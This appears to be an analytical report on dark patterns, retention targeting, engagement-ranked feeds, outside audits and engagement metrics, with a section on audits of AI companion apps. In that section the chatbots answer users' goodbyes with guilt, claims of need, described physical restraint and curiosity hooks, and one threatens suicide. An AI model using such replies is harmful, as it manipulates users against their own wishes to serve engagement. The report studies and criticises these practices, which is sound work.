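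Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used field experiments at two companies to compare contacting the customers most likely to leave with contacting those most likely to respond. According to an American Marketing Association award statement, a North American membership organization added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. Ascarza used part of the data to predict how each customer would respond. Choosing customers by predicted response instead of by risk of leaving reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

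Ascarza calculated what each of the two targeting rules would have achieved, using customers who had received the offer at random. Neither company tried the rules side by side. The method is sound if the sample is large enough, but an actual trial would be more convincing. The Amazon study by Li and colleagues, in which a message tended to do harm among customers with low retention scores, used the same kind of calculation.

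*A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a similar case. A mobile operator with annual churn of 9% sent a retention offer to all its customers, and churn rose to 10%. When it used an uplift model to choose 30% of them for the offer, churn fell to 7.8%. These changes over time could have other causes, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments.

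Repeated offers also become less effective. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) analyzed 140 text-message campaigns that a Middle Eastern phone company ran over about two years. The data covered about 580,000 customers, and each week the company randomly withheld the messages from some eligible customers. Customers responded less the more offers they had already received, and their responsiveness recovered only slowly. An ordinary A/B test of one campaign misses this decline because it shows up in the results of later campaigns.

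About two-thirds of the variation in the campaigns' effects came from lasting differences between customers that the company's usual data didn't capture. The design and timing of the offers mattered much less. A targeting rule that used these differences raised revenue modestly on average, and by more than 10% in some campaigns, while contacting far fewer people.

That may benefit customers who dislike marketing, but the customers most responsive to offers may include people who struggle to resist them, as RTM's gambling case suggests.

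### Ranked feeds and what users say they want

The effects of a feed are less concrete than an unwanted charge. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured them by asking people about the posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users through an online platform for paid survey work. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

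Since everyone rated tweets from both feeds, differences between users can't explain the results. Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, which is close to a medium effect by the usual convention. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They made readers feel somewhat worse about that side.

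The ranked feed made people feel more of all four emotions in the survey, which were happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms partly for their effect on retention. The result suggests that a feed can bring people back by provoking strong feelings, whether or not they are pleasant.

Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected when the researchers asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like them. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes this gap between engagement and considered preference. The preference finding covers only political tweets, so it doesn't show that people disliked the ranked feed as a whole.

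Ranking by what users say they want would have drawbacks too. The researchers built a third feed for each person from the tweets that person had rated most highly. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have favored posts that agreed with the user's existing views. Survey answers can also be a little idealized. Someone may sincerely say they want less political argument and still be glad, on reflection, to have read some.

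Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values 715 US users said they held with the values expressed in the posts X promoted to them. They attribute the mismatch they found to tensions within engagement itself. If they are right, predicting clicks and replies more accurately wouldn't remove it.

### Does ranking change people's political views?

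A feed that briefly makes people angry doesn't necessarily change their opinions. In the largest test of this, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. The study, published in 2023, included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on their polarization, political knowledge or most other attitudes the researchers measured.

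This is strong evidence against the claim that engagement ranking quickly polarizes the average user. A chronological feed also isn't necessarily healthier, since it showed users more untrustworthy content. But three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of use. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ranked feed may have been less harmful than usual.

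Like Facebook's own tests, the study couldn't show how ranking changes what publishers and political parties post, because both groups saw posts from the same sources. Measuring this would require changing the ranking for whole countries or regions and observing how publishers respond.

A smaller experiment on X suggests another reason why switching off an algorithm may do little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 US users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and published their results in 2026. For people who had previously used the chronological feed, turning on the algorithm increased engagement and moved some of their political opinions to the right. Turning it off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological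 feed.

The two experiments are compatible. Almost everyone in the 2020 study had used a ranked feed for years, so it measured only the effect of turning one off. The experiment on X also found no significant effect on hostility between supporters of different parties. Its results are specific to a platform whose algorithm promoted conservative content at the time, and a different ranking system might shift opinions in another direction or not at all.

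### Where the experiments and the court cases meet

The experiments make several of the allegations against subscription companies more credible. Amazon's employees wrote that the wording of a button caused people to join Prime unintentionally, and Luguri and Strahilevitz found that a page's design can more than double acceptance of the same offer. Some Amazon members entered the Iliad cancellation flow, stayed, and then used no benefits for 90 days. They resemble the newspaper subscribers who never visited the paper's site. The newspaper had those subscribers without a six-click cancellation process, which makes it harder to attribute unused memberships to obstruction alone.

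Miller and colleagues' findings are more favorable to the companies in one respect, because most readers who were prone to inertia saw the risk and protected themselves. But they could do this only because they knew the terms. The FTC alleged that many Prime members didn't realize they were joining, and people can't protect themselves from a renewal they don't know about. The newspaper experiment therefore supports clear disclosure more than it supports leaving customers to look after themselves.

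The newspaper and the mobile operator show that a company can misjudge its own interests when it relies on a narrow measure of retention. Such practices can still make money, though. Prime kept growing, and Einav and colleagues' estimates suggest that inertia is very profitable for some services. Companies with a steady supply of new customers, or with few competitors, may lose little by annoying people.

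None of these experiments randomly assigned customers to a short or a long cancellation flow and then tracked their payments, their use of the service and whether they regretted staying. That comparison would settle much of the dispute over Iliad and Uber One. Companies that test their cancellation pages already have most of the data. They would only have to keep tracking both groups for a few months after the test and ask the customers who stayed whether they had meant to.

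None of the experiments tested a model that selects which customers face an obstacle, such as a longer cancellation flow for those likely to give up. The studies of uplift models tested messages and discounts, which a customer can ignore. A company could apply the same mathematics to obstacles, and the customers with the highest scores would be those most easily prevented from leaving.

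## Audits of live products by outsiders

Anyone can audit an app by opening it, trying to leave and recording what happens. Auditors do not need the company's permission, and they can cover hundreds of businesses that no regulator has sued. Researchers and consumer agencies have used such audits to count dark patterns and to record how chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. These audits reveal much less about why a product behaves as it does.

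### A program that went shopping

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues wrote a program that behaved like a customer on shopping sites. It found product pages, chose a size or colour, put the item in the cart and went towards the checkout without buying anything. It collected about 13 million pieces of text from 53,180 product pages on 11,286 English-language sites.

Removing duplicates left 1.3 million pieces of text, which software sorted into 10,277 clusters of similar wording. One researcher picked out 1,768 clusters that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers judged a sample of 200 of these, with an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. After they resolved their disagreements, one researcher judged the rest.

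The team found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those it checked. Low-stock warnings (632) and countdown timers (393) were the most common. The team found only 31 sites that made a subscription hard to cancel, but its program could detect these only from what the sites disclosed, such as a line in the terms requiring a phone call. The program never signed up for a membership, so it would have missed a cancellation flow like Amazon's Iliad.

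The 11% figure is too low in that it leaves out most tricks that depend on colour or layout and everything that happens after a purchase. It may also be too high, because it includes messages that may be true, such as a notice that only three coats are left. To identify false messages, Mathur and colleagues revisited sites every four hours for five days. Of the 393 timers, 157 were deceptive because they restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after they ran out. In all, the researchers could show that 183 sites, or 1.6%, displayed something deceptive.

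They also identified 22 outside companies whose software displays messages about other shoppers' activity, and found it on 1,066 of the sites. One of these companies had a web page about creating fake orders, titled "Fake it till you make it". A shop can therefore buy a dark pattern ready-made, without training a model or running its own tests.

Researchers have since tried to automate the judging too. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) provides a dataset for training and comparing detection software. But dark patterns are rare among ordinary text, so even a good detector raises many false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the 1.3 million pieces of text in the 2019 study would produce about 13,000 false alarms, compared with fewer than 2,000 real cases, so people would still have to check the results.

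### The 2024 sweep of subscriptions

Between January 29 and February 2, 2024, officials from 27 consumer protection authorities in 26 countries reviewed 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions (FTC, 2024). Nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern, and nearly 67% used more than one. The most common kinds were hiding or delaying important information and presenting choices in a way that favoured the business.

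The sevenfold difference between these figures doesn't measure growth in dark patterns since 2019, because the agencies looked only at subscription services and could count visual tricks that a text-based crawler misses. They also selected the sites, so 76% isn't an estimate for all subscription companies. The sweep identified only "possible" dark patterns and made no finding that any of the companies had broken the law.

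Checking each site for several patterns increases the risk of a false positive. Suppose officials check for six patterns and wrongly report each one on 10% of the sites that lack it. If the errors are independent, 47% of clean sites would appear to have at least one pattern, but only 11% would appear to have two or more. Random errors are therefore a less likely explanation for the 67% of sites reported to have two or more patterns than for the 76% reported to have at least one. The 67% figure would still be too high if officials consistently classified an ordinary sales technique as a dark pattern.

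### What companion apps say when users leave

AI companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and two of them, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Some users say goodbye before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A company can detect a farewell and respond before the user leaves.

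To test how apps use that moment, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After GPT-4o had exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or conversation each time. The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but the researchers staged everything except the apps' replies.

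Two of the authors sorted the replies into six categories of manipulation, which included suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, had none in 200. The often-quoted 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

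The two coders agreed almost perfectly, so they applied the categories consistently, but some of the replies they counted may not have been manipulative. The most common type was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon, and a polite friend might also say "You're leaving already?" Without that category, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative, including claims that the chatbot needed the user and refusals to let them go.

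The study doesn't show whether the companies wanted these replies. Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, and one written as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye because that is his role. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training the model to raise engagement or from developers' instructions, or is an unplanned side effect. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. De Freitas and colleagues interpret its result as a sign that an app's purpose affects its behaviour, which is plausible, but one app that differs from the others in many ways can't establish this.

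### The reply that worked best cost the least

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and say goodbye. Jessie gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

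| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it is too soon to leave | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies increased the time people stayed and the number of messages they sent. The widely reported increase of "up to 14" times refers to messages, and it is large because people who got the neutral reply sent so few. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer and added between three and four messages.

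Those extra messages don't show that people enjoyed the conversations more. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many replied out of politeness. One wrote "You have been more than enough" to reassure a chatbot that kept pleading. Anger also led people to write more, although it didn't keep them longer. About a third of those Jessie had grabbed by the arm reacted negatively, for example by asking whether it was threatening them, and an engagement metric would count that question as a gain.

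The hint, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked by making people more curious than the neutral reply did. It didn't make them any happier to continue. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint was just as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

This reply also had no detectable effect on people's intent to stop using the app, while the clingy and coercive replies raised it by more than 20 points. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at detecting this kind of manipulation. But participants in his own data rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed it without minding enough to leave. A company that tested all five replies, using cancellations as a guardrail metric, could therefore reject the crude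 ones and launch the hint.

Participants in the experiments said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to keep talking. Each person got one such reply from a chatbot they had just met, and a user who hears "one more thing" every night for a month might learn to ignore it or come to resent it. Their stated intent to leave was about an imaginary app, which nobody could quit.

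### What longer-term users report

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people aged 18 to 25 about their romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users into continuing, claimed to need their care and in some cases begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study can't show how common such behaviour is, partly because the researchers approached some people who had already written publicly about their experiences. But it shows that appeals similar to those in the farewell audit occur in relationships that users chose for themselves, where guilt may have more force than it does with a stranger.

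*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) offers contrary evidence on a related question, from a randomized trial in which participants either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, 40 people reported that they had kept playing the word games after the study, while 14 had kept using the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial of this design with 183 participants as evidence that complicates the claim that companions are inherently addictive. The result is reassuring about the average person assigned a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about people who seek one out because they are lonely, or about apps that discourage them from leaving.

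Replika responded to the farewell study by telling Wired that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks. That claim and the study's findings could both be accurate, since 69% of Replika's replies in the audit contained no manipulation. Replika could show how often its real users receive manipulative replies by publishing a count from its own records.

### What a visitor can't see

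Outside audits record how a product behaves at one time, towards one kind of visitor. A crawler that visited Amazon's checkout in the autumn of 2020 and again the next year would have recorded a clearer Prime page and then a return to a less clear one, but not the fall in sign-ups that prompted the reversal. Nguyen said in her 2024 speech that people can often see a dark pattern on the screen, but they also need to ask which incentives led to it.

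Targeting is especially hard to detect from outside. Suppose a company shows a longer cancellation flow to 5% of its customers, chosen at random. An auditor with 20 accounts has a 36% chance of missing it and would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the company instead uses a model to select long-standing customers who rarely open the app, no number of new accounts will reveal the longer flow. Both the shopping crawler and the farewell study relied on visitors with little or no history, so neither could have found an obstacle aimed at particular people.

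An auditor could create accounts with different histories, such as heavy and light use, and compare what each account is shown. This can reveal that a company treats customers differently, but the auditor would generally need internal records to learn whether a model or a simple rule produced the difference, what the system was designed to maximize, or which fairer version the company had tested and rejected.

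### How Amazon withheld documents from the FTC

Even a regulator with legal power to demand such records can wait years for them. The FTC began investigating Prime in March 2021, and Amazon handed over 29,998 documents during the investigation. It withheld many others, claiming they were privileged (confidential communications made to get or give legal advice). The FTC questioned these claims in January and April 2024. Amazon's outside lawyers replied that the company had reviewed the documents thoroughly and that the agency misunderstood how in-house lawyers work.

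About a year later, Amazon rechecked its claims and withdrew 91% of them. Between April and May 22, 2025, it produced another 69,909 documents, more than twice as many as the FTC had received during the investigation. The deadline for gathering evidence was April 25, and the agency had already questioned important witnesses without these documents.

In June 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington gave the FTC 90 more days to gather evidence and ordered Amazon to pay the agency's legal costs for the extra work. It also required Amazon to get permission before using documents produced after March 19 to support its own case. Judge John Chun left open whether Amazon had acted in bad faith, and heard arguments on July 2. Amazon's lawyer said the company had agreed to a second review without a court order, and that this "huge effort" was the reason the FTC had the documents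 (Courthouse News, *FTC urges judge to hold Amazon in 'bad faith' for withholding evidence*, 2025).

Eight days later, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington found that Amazon's conduct had been "tantamount to bad faith" and seemed to come from a desire for a tactical advantage. The judge described several of the withheld documents, none of which contained any apparent legal advice:

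- An employee who wasn't a lawyer told a colleague to mark anything about accidental sign-ups as privileged.
- Another employee added a lawyer to an email chain called "Prime Customer Confusion" in order to make it privileged.
- Jamil Ghani, the vice president responsible for Prime, shared a news article about the FTC's investigation and told staff to be "diligent" about marking documents.
- An in-house lawyer told staff to delete a presentation about unintentional sign-ups because it was sensitive and lacked the privilege markings.

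The judge was able to read that presentation, so a copy had survived. Amazon argued that business and legal advice are especially hard to tell apart, but didn't tell the court which of its decisions had been difficult. The judge added only a formal reprimand to the earlier sanctions.

Amazon's employees applied the label to the subject the FTC was investigating, so the documents most useful to an auditor were among the hardest to get. This makes thin internal evidence in the other cases harder to interpret, since a company with few memos about customer confusion may have few confused customers or may have hidden the memos better. However, the ruling concerns Amazon's conduct in one lawsuit and doesn't show how other companies label their documents.

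### Complaints, official demands and EU access rights

Complaints are the easiest internal evidence to obtain, because customers supply them. The FTC said it received nearly 70 a day about subscriptions and other negative options in 2024, up from 42 a day in 2021. The rise could reflect worse practices, more subscriptions or more publicity about how to complain. Complaints are most useful for helping investigators decide where to look, as with AOL. They don't come from people who don't know they are paying, or from users of a companion app who stayed to hear one more thing and didn't mind.

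The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it sent such orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after launch. These questions cover much of what the farewell study couldn't, but only one of the study's six apps, Character.ai, belongs to a company that received an order.

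Such inquiries are slow, and the public sees only part of what the agency learns. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. US law restricts what confidential business information the agency can release. The public may therefore learn that chatbot companies commonly track return visits, but not which company launched a change after seeing those visits rise.

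The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more direct access, but only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under rules that took effect on October 29, 2025, approved researchers can request internal data to study broad risks to society. The rules' examples of such data include A/B test results, which would be a substantial advance on studying a feed through a browser extension. Companies can ask regulators to change a request that would expose trade secrets. Researchers have had trouble getting even public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it too burdensome to obtain.

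The same platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors judge whether a platform has met each of its duties under the Act, in reports that companies began publishing in late 2024. An auditor with access to staff and systems can check far more than a crawler can. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and can remove confidential material from the public version. Because the audit tests compliance with the Act, it needn't examine whether retained users were glad they stayed. Most subscription businesses fall outside these rules because they are too small or don't host content from users.

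### The records an auditor would need

None of these routes routinely gives outsiders all the records in this table.

| Record | What it should contain | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment log | Every version tested, including those never launched, with dates, group sizes and results | Which clearer designs did the company reject? |
| Launch decisions | Who decided, which results they saw and what reasons they gave | Did managers know about the harm? |
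| Guardrail results | Limits set before the test, and any exceptions | Did someone overrule a warning? |
| Objectives and targeting | Reward weights, chatbots' standing instructions, model scores and cutoffs | Did a learned model decide who faced an obstacle? |
| Later use by saved customers | Payments, use, refunds and complaints for everyone who entered each flow | Did the people who stayed want to? |

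The log has to include abandoned tests, because a list of launches would omit every safer design that lost. The last record has to cover everyone who began to cancel, so that the test groups stay comparable. For many purposes, totals for each group would be enough, and the company would not have to hand over anyone's name or messages.

An auditor could start with a random sample of a platform's tests. If the platform runs 10,000 tests a year and 1% of them make leaving harder, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. The auditor could then examine all the tests that changed sign-up, cancellation or notifications. This works only if the platform's log of tests is complete, which the auditor can check by comparing it with the software's record of which users saw which version.

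Amazon's privilege claims suggest that the testing system itself should create such records when a test begins. Staff can add a lawyer to an email after they see an embarrassing result, but it is much harder to argue that a table of sign-ups is legal advice. Staff can more easily word a memo explaining a launch carefully, or not write one, so an auditor should give more weight to the sequence of results and launches than to the stated reasons.

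There is a precedent for requiring a company to keep part of this material. Nguyen describes an FTC order that made Publishers Clearing House, a sweepstakes company accused of misleading consumers, preserve any behavioural or psychological research and usability tests. But a company can comply with such an order by doing less research. Requiring it to measure whether customers persuaded not to cancel go on to use what they pay for would remove that option.

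## Changes companies made to their own metrics

Some companies have found through their own experiments that a metric was misleading. Google, Facebook and YouTube each tested changes whose long-run effects differed from those a short test would have shown, and Google rewrote the rule it used to judge changes to its ads. Other companies have tried to include users' opinions in what their systems optimize.

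### Google's experiments on ad blindness

An extra ad on a search results page usually brings in more money that day. If the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang call this "ads blindness" and describe how their team at Google measured it.

Running an A/B test for longer didn't separate the effect of what people had learned from the effect of the page itself. People who see more ads click differently for both reasons, and the season or another software update can change the page's effect by more than the entire effect of learning. The team therefore ended each test with a period in which both groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before.

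That method produced no result until the test ended, often after several months. To track learning during the test, the team gave the new version to a fresh random set of users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same ads as people who had used the new version for weeks, but had not had time to learn from them. The difference between the two groups on a given day showed how much the longer-exposed users had learned so far.

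After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. In an invented example, extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once, but willingness to click eventually falls by 8%, with half of the remaining fall happening each month. Revenue is still up 2.5% after two weeks, so a company relying on a two-week test would keep the extra ads. The gain disappears after about six weeks, and revenue eventually settles 3.4% below its original level.

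Google couldn't spend three months testing every change, so it used its completed studies to find short-term measurements that predicted how users would learn to respond to ads. The important ones were the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to, according to *Focusing on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015). Google added these predictions to the overall criterion it used to evaluate experiments. In 2011, it also changed the formula that selects and orders ads to account for their long-term effect. On phones, it cut the number of search ads by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

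This is a clear case of a company correcting a proxy and accepting fewer ads as a result. However, the model was based on few studies, some of which tested similar changes. The team also found the effects of changing the page's appearance much harder to predict than the effects of changing the ads themselves. The new criterion was therefore least reliable for changes in appearance that might mislead people, such as making an ad look more like an ordinary search result.

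### Fewer notifications

Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook test, lasting more than a year, in which some users received only the notifications the company considered relevant. These users spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first but more after a year, so a test of ordinary length would have shown only the drop. Notifications can prompt immediate visits, but people who get too many pointless ones learn to ignore them all.

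Instagram has cut notifications too. Meta (2022) describes replacing a click-prediction model with a kind of uplift model, which favoured notifications that changed what users did. The new model sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement.

Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports another large cut in notifications, this time by penalizing repetitive ones, along with a higher click-through rate. That rate can rise even when fewer notifications are useful. If an app sends 100 notifications and people open 10, the rate is 10%. If it sends 60 and people open 9, the rate is 15%. Users may well have welcomed the change, but the click-through rate can't establish that.

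### Where a longer horizon helps

These results support the hopeful view that what harms customers eventually harms the company, so a company that looks far enough ahead will treat people well. YouTube and Facebook provide further evidence. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, it lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but by three months watch time was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

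Such reversals seem to be rare. Most of the experts at the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper thought that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make a better story. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Pinterest found that badges, the small alerts on an app's icon, raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later, so a longer test would still have favoured them. But two months may be too short, since the newspaper in Miller and colleagues' experiment took about a year to lose its advantage from automatic renewal.

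Users' long-run response to fewer ads can also be weak. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of ads raised time on the platform by only 6%. If users stay almost as long however many ads they see, the goal of increasing their time gives Facebook little reason to show fewer.

Ads may not matter much to Facebook's users. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, almost free of ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) offered people with and without ads cash to give up Facebook for a month, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. Users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the median value they put on it was $31.04 a month, against $31.95 for those without ads, a difference that was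 not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the result is still evidence against treating time spent as a measure of benefit, even in a long experiment.

Customers can discipline a company only if they notice the harm and can respond, so a charge they don't know about goes unchallenged. Suppose a customer pays $15 a month by mistake and has an 18% chance of noticing and cancelling after each payment, about the rate at which Einav and colleagues estimate people reconsider subscriptions. The company collects $15 in the first month and an average of $76 over a year. A year-long test therefore makes the mistake look five times as profitable as a one-month test does, unless the company also counts refunds, complaints and lost future business.

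Compulsive gamblers notice their losses but may be unable to stop. An operator that maximizes revenue over five years instead of one month has a reason to keep such customers from going broke too quickly, but no similar reason to help them quit. The company therefore needs some measure of the customer's interests as well as a longer time horizon.

### Asking people whether they were satisfied

When YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change because clicks had rewarded misleading titles. It later concluded that people also regret some of the time they spend watching, so it tried to measure satisfaction directly. According to YouTube, it asks users to rate videos from one to five stars and counts viewing as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. A model trained on these answers predicts how everyone else would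 have answered, and YouTube withholds some answers from training to check the predictions.

Missing survey answers are hard to predict. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) says one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual responses, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still improve a ranking over billions of views, but the "satisfaction" they measure is mostly a rough guess from behaviour.

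Mozilla disputes that YouTube puts satisfaction first, and cites a 2019 paper in which Google engineers described balancing it against engagement. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube still used clicks and watch time alongside surveys in 2025. Outsiders would need to know how YouTube weights these measures to tell which counts more when they conflict. Satisfaction shouldn't always take priority. YouTube notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and it overrides the satisfaction ratings for such content.

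The Chinese video app Kuaishou has gone further in building users' survey answers into its ranking. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", which appears on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, so the app receives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. To stop clicks and watch time from outweighing the answers, a small separate part of the model learns only from the answers, and training then adjusts the main ranking towards that part's predictions.

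In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and time in the app rose by 0.4% and 0.3%. The gains were small, and because both measures rose, the test doesn't show what Kuaishou would do if satisfaction rose while time fell. The question appears during the video, so it can't capture regret the next morning. The researchers validated it partly by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more. The most valuable question would identify videos that people watch to the end and wish they hadn't, but it would look faulty by that standard.

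Broad satisfaction surveys can miss a problem. In a 2018 test, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula, which rewarded angry posts, slightly increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes move such measures too little to detect, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that a change is harmless.

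An intervention meant to protect users can backfire if the recommender still learns from engagement. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with a control group, and total use was still higher weeks after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender treated views of these clips as a sign of interest in celebrity videos and served more of them.

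### A proxy for chatbots that bring people back

Meta now predicts how a new version of a chatbot will affect engagement before any user tries it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the chance that the user will start another session within six hours of the current one ending. Each candidate version responds to the same 4,832 saved conversations. The system averages the classifier's scores for that version and combines the average with other information to predict the version's effect on engagement over seven days.

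The researchers finalized the system and then tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It scored 81% on a measure that penalizes both false calls and missed effects, compared with 34% for the classifier alone. The classifier predicted a significant effect in the wrong direction 31 times, and the system never did. The system takes account of each candidate's class, and most of the improvement came from comparisons between more and less capable classes of model. When both versions belonged to the same class, as they usually do in the decisions Meta uses the system for, it scored 67% and the classifier scored 63%, a difference that could be due to chance.

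In an earlier batch, the classifier alone got the direction wrong in all 22 comparisons between classes. It may be inaccurate on unfamiliar responses. Or people may return quickly to a weaker assistant because they have to ask again.

Li, Nath and colleagues acknowledge that a return within six hours may mean that the assistant was useful or that it wasn't, and that a system tuned to engagement can reward needlessly long conversations. They therefore do not use the prediction as a launch criterion or a measure of welfare. They use it only to help decide which versions to test, and launches still depend on randomized experiments and human review.

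This is a sensible limit, but the proxy still has a lot of influence. Suppose a team writes 40 versions of a chatbot's standing instructions and tests the four with the highest predicted engagement. The reviewers can protect users only by choosing among those four. If the experiments also measure engagement, the versions are selected for engagement twice before anyone asks whether users were better off.

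The audit can't show how often the proxy discards a version that would have helped users, because it covers only completed experiments. It also has no breakdown by language or user group, so a version that greatly helped a small group could be dropped unnoticed. Meta could estimate these losses by testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked versions and measuring more than return visits.

### Guardrail metrics

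A guardrail can protect customers if it measures a harm that the main metric rewards. In the earlier worked example, among people who tried to cancel, the long cancellation flow increased the share paying for a service they didn't use from 4% to 15%. A limit on that share would have blocked the long flow.

The rule for passing also matters. Suppose the company will tolerate a rise of one percentage point and tests each version on 1,000 people. If the true share rises from 4% to 5%, the test has only about a 19% chance of finding a statistically significant increase, so a rule of "launch unless we find significant harm" would usually let the change through. Requiring evidence that the rise is below one point is safer, but a harmless change then needs about 6,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing.

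Larger tests take longer, and each added guardrail metric can raise a false alarm. With 20 independent guardrails that each have a 5% false-positive rate, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Managers who constantly see false alarms will start to overrule real alarms too.

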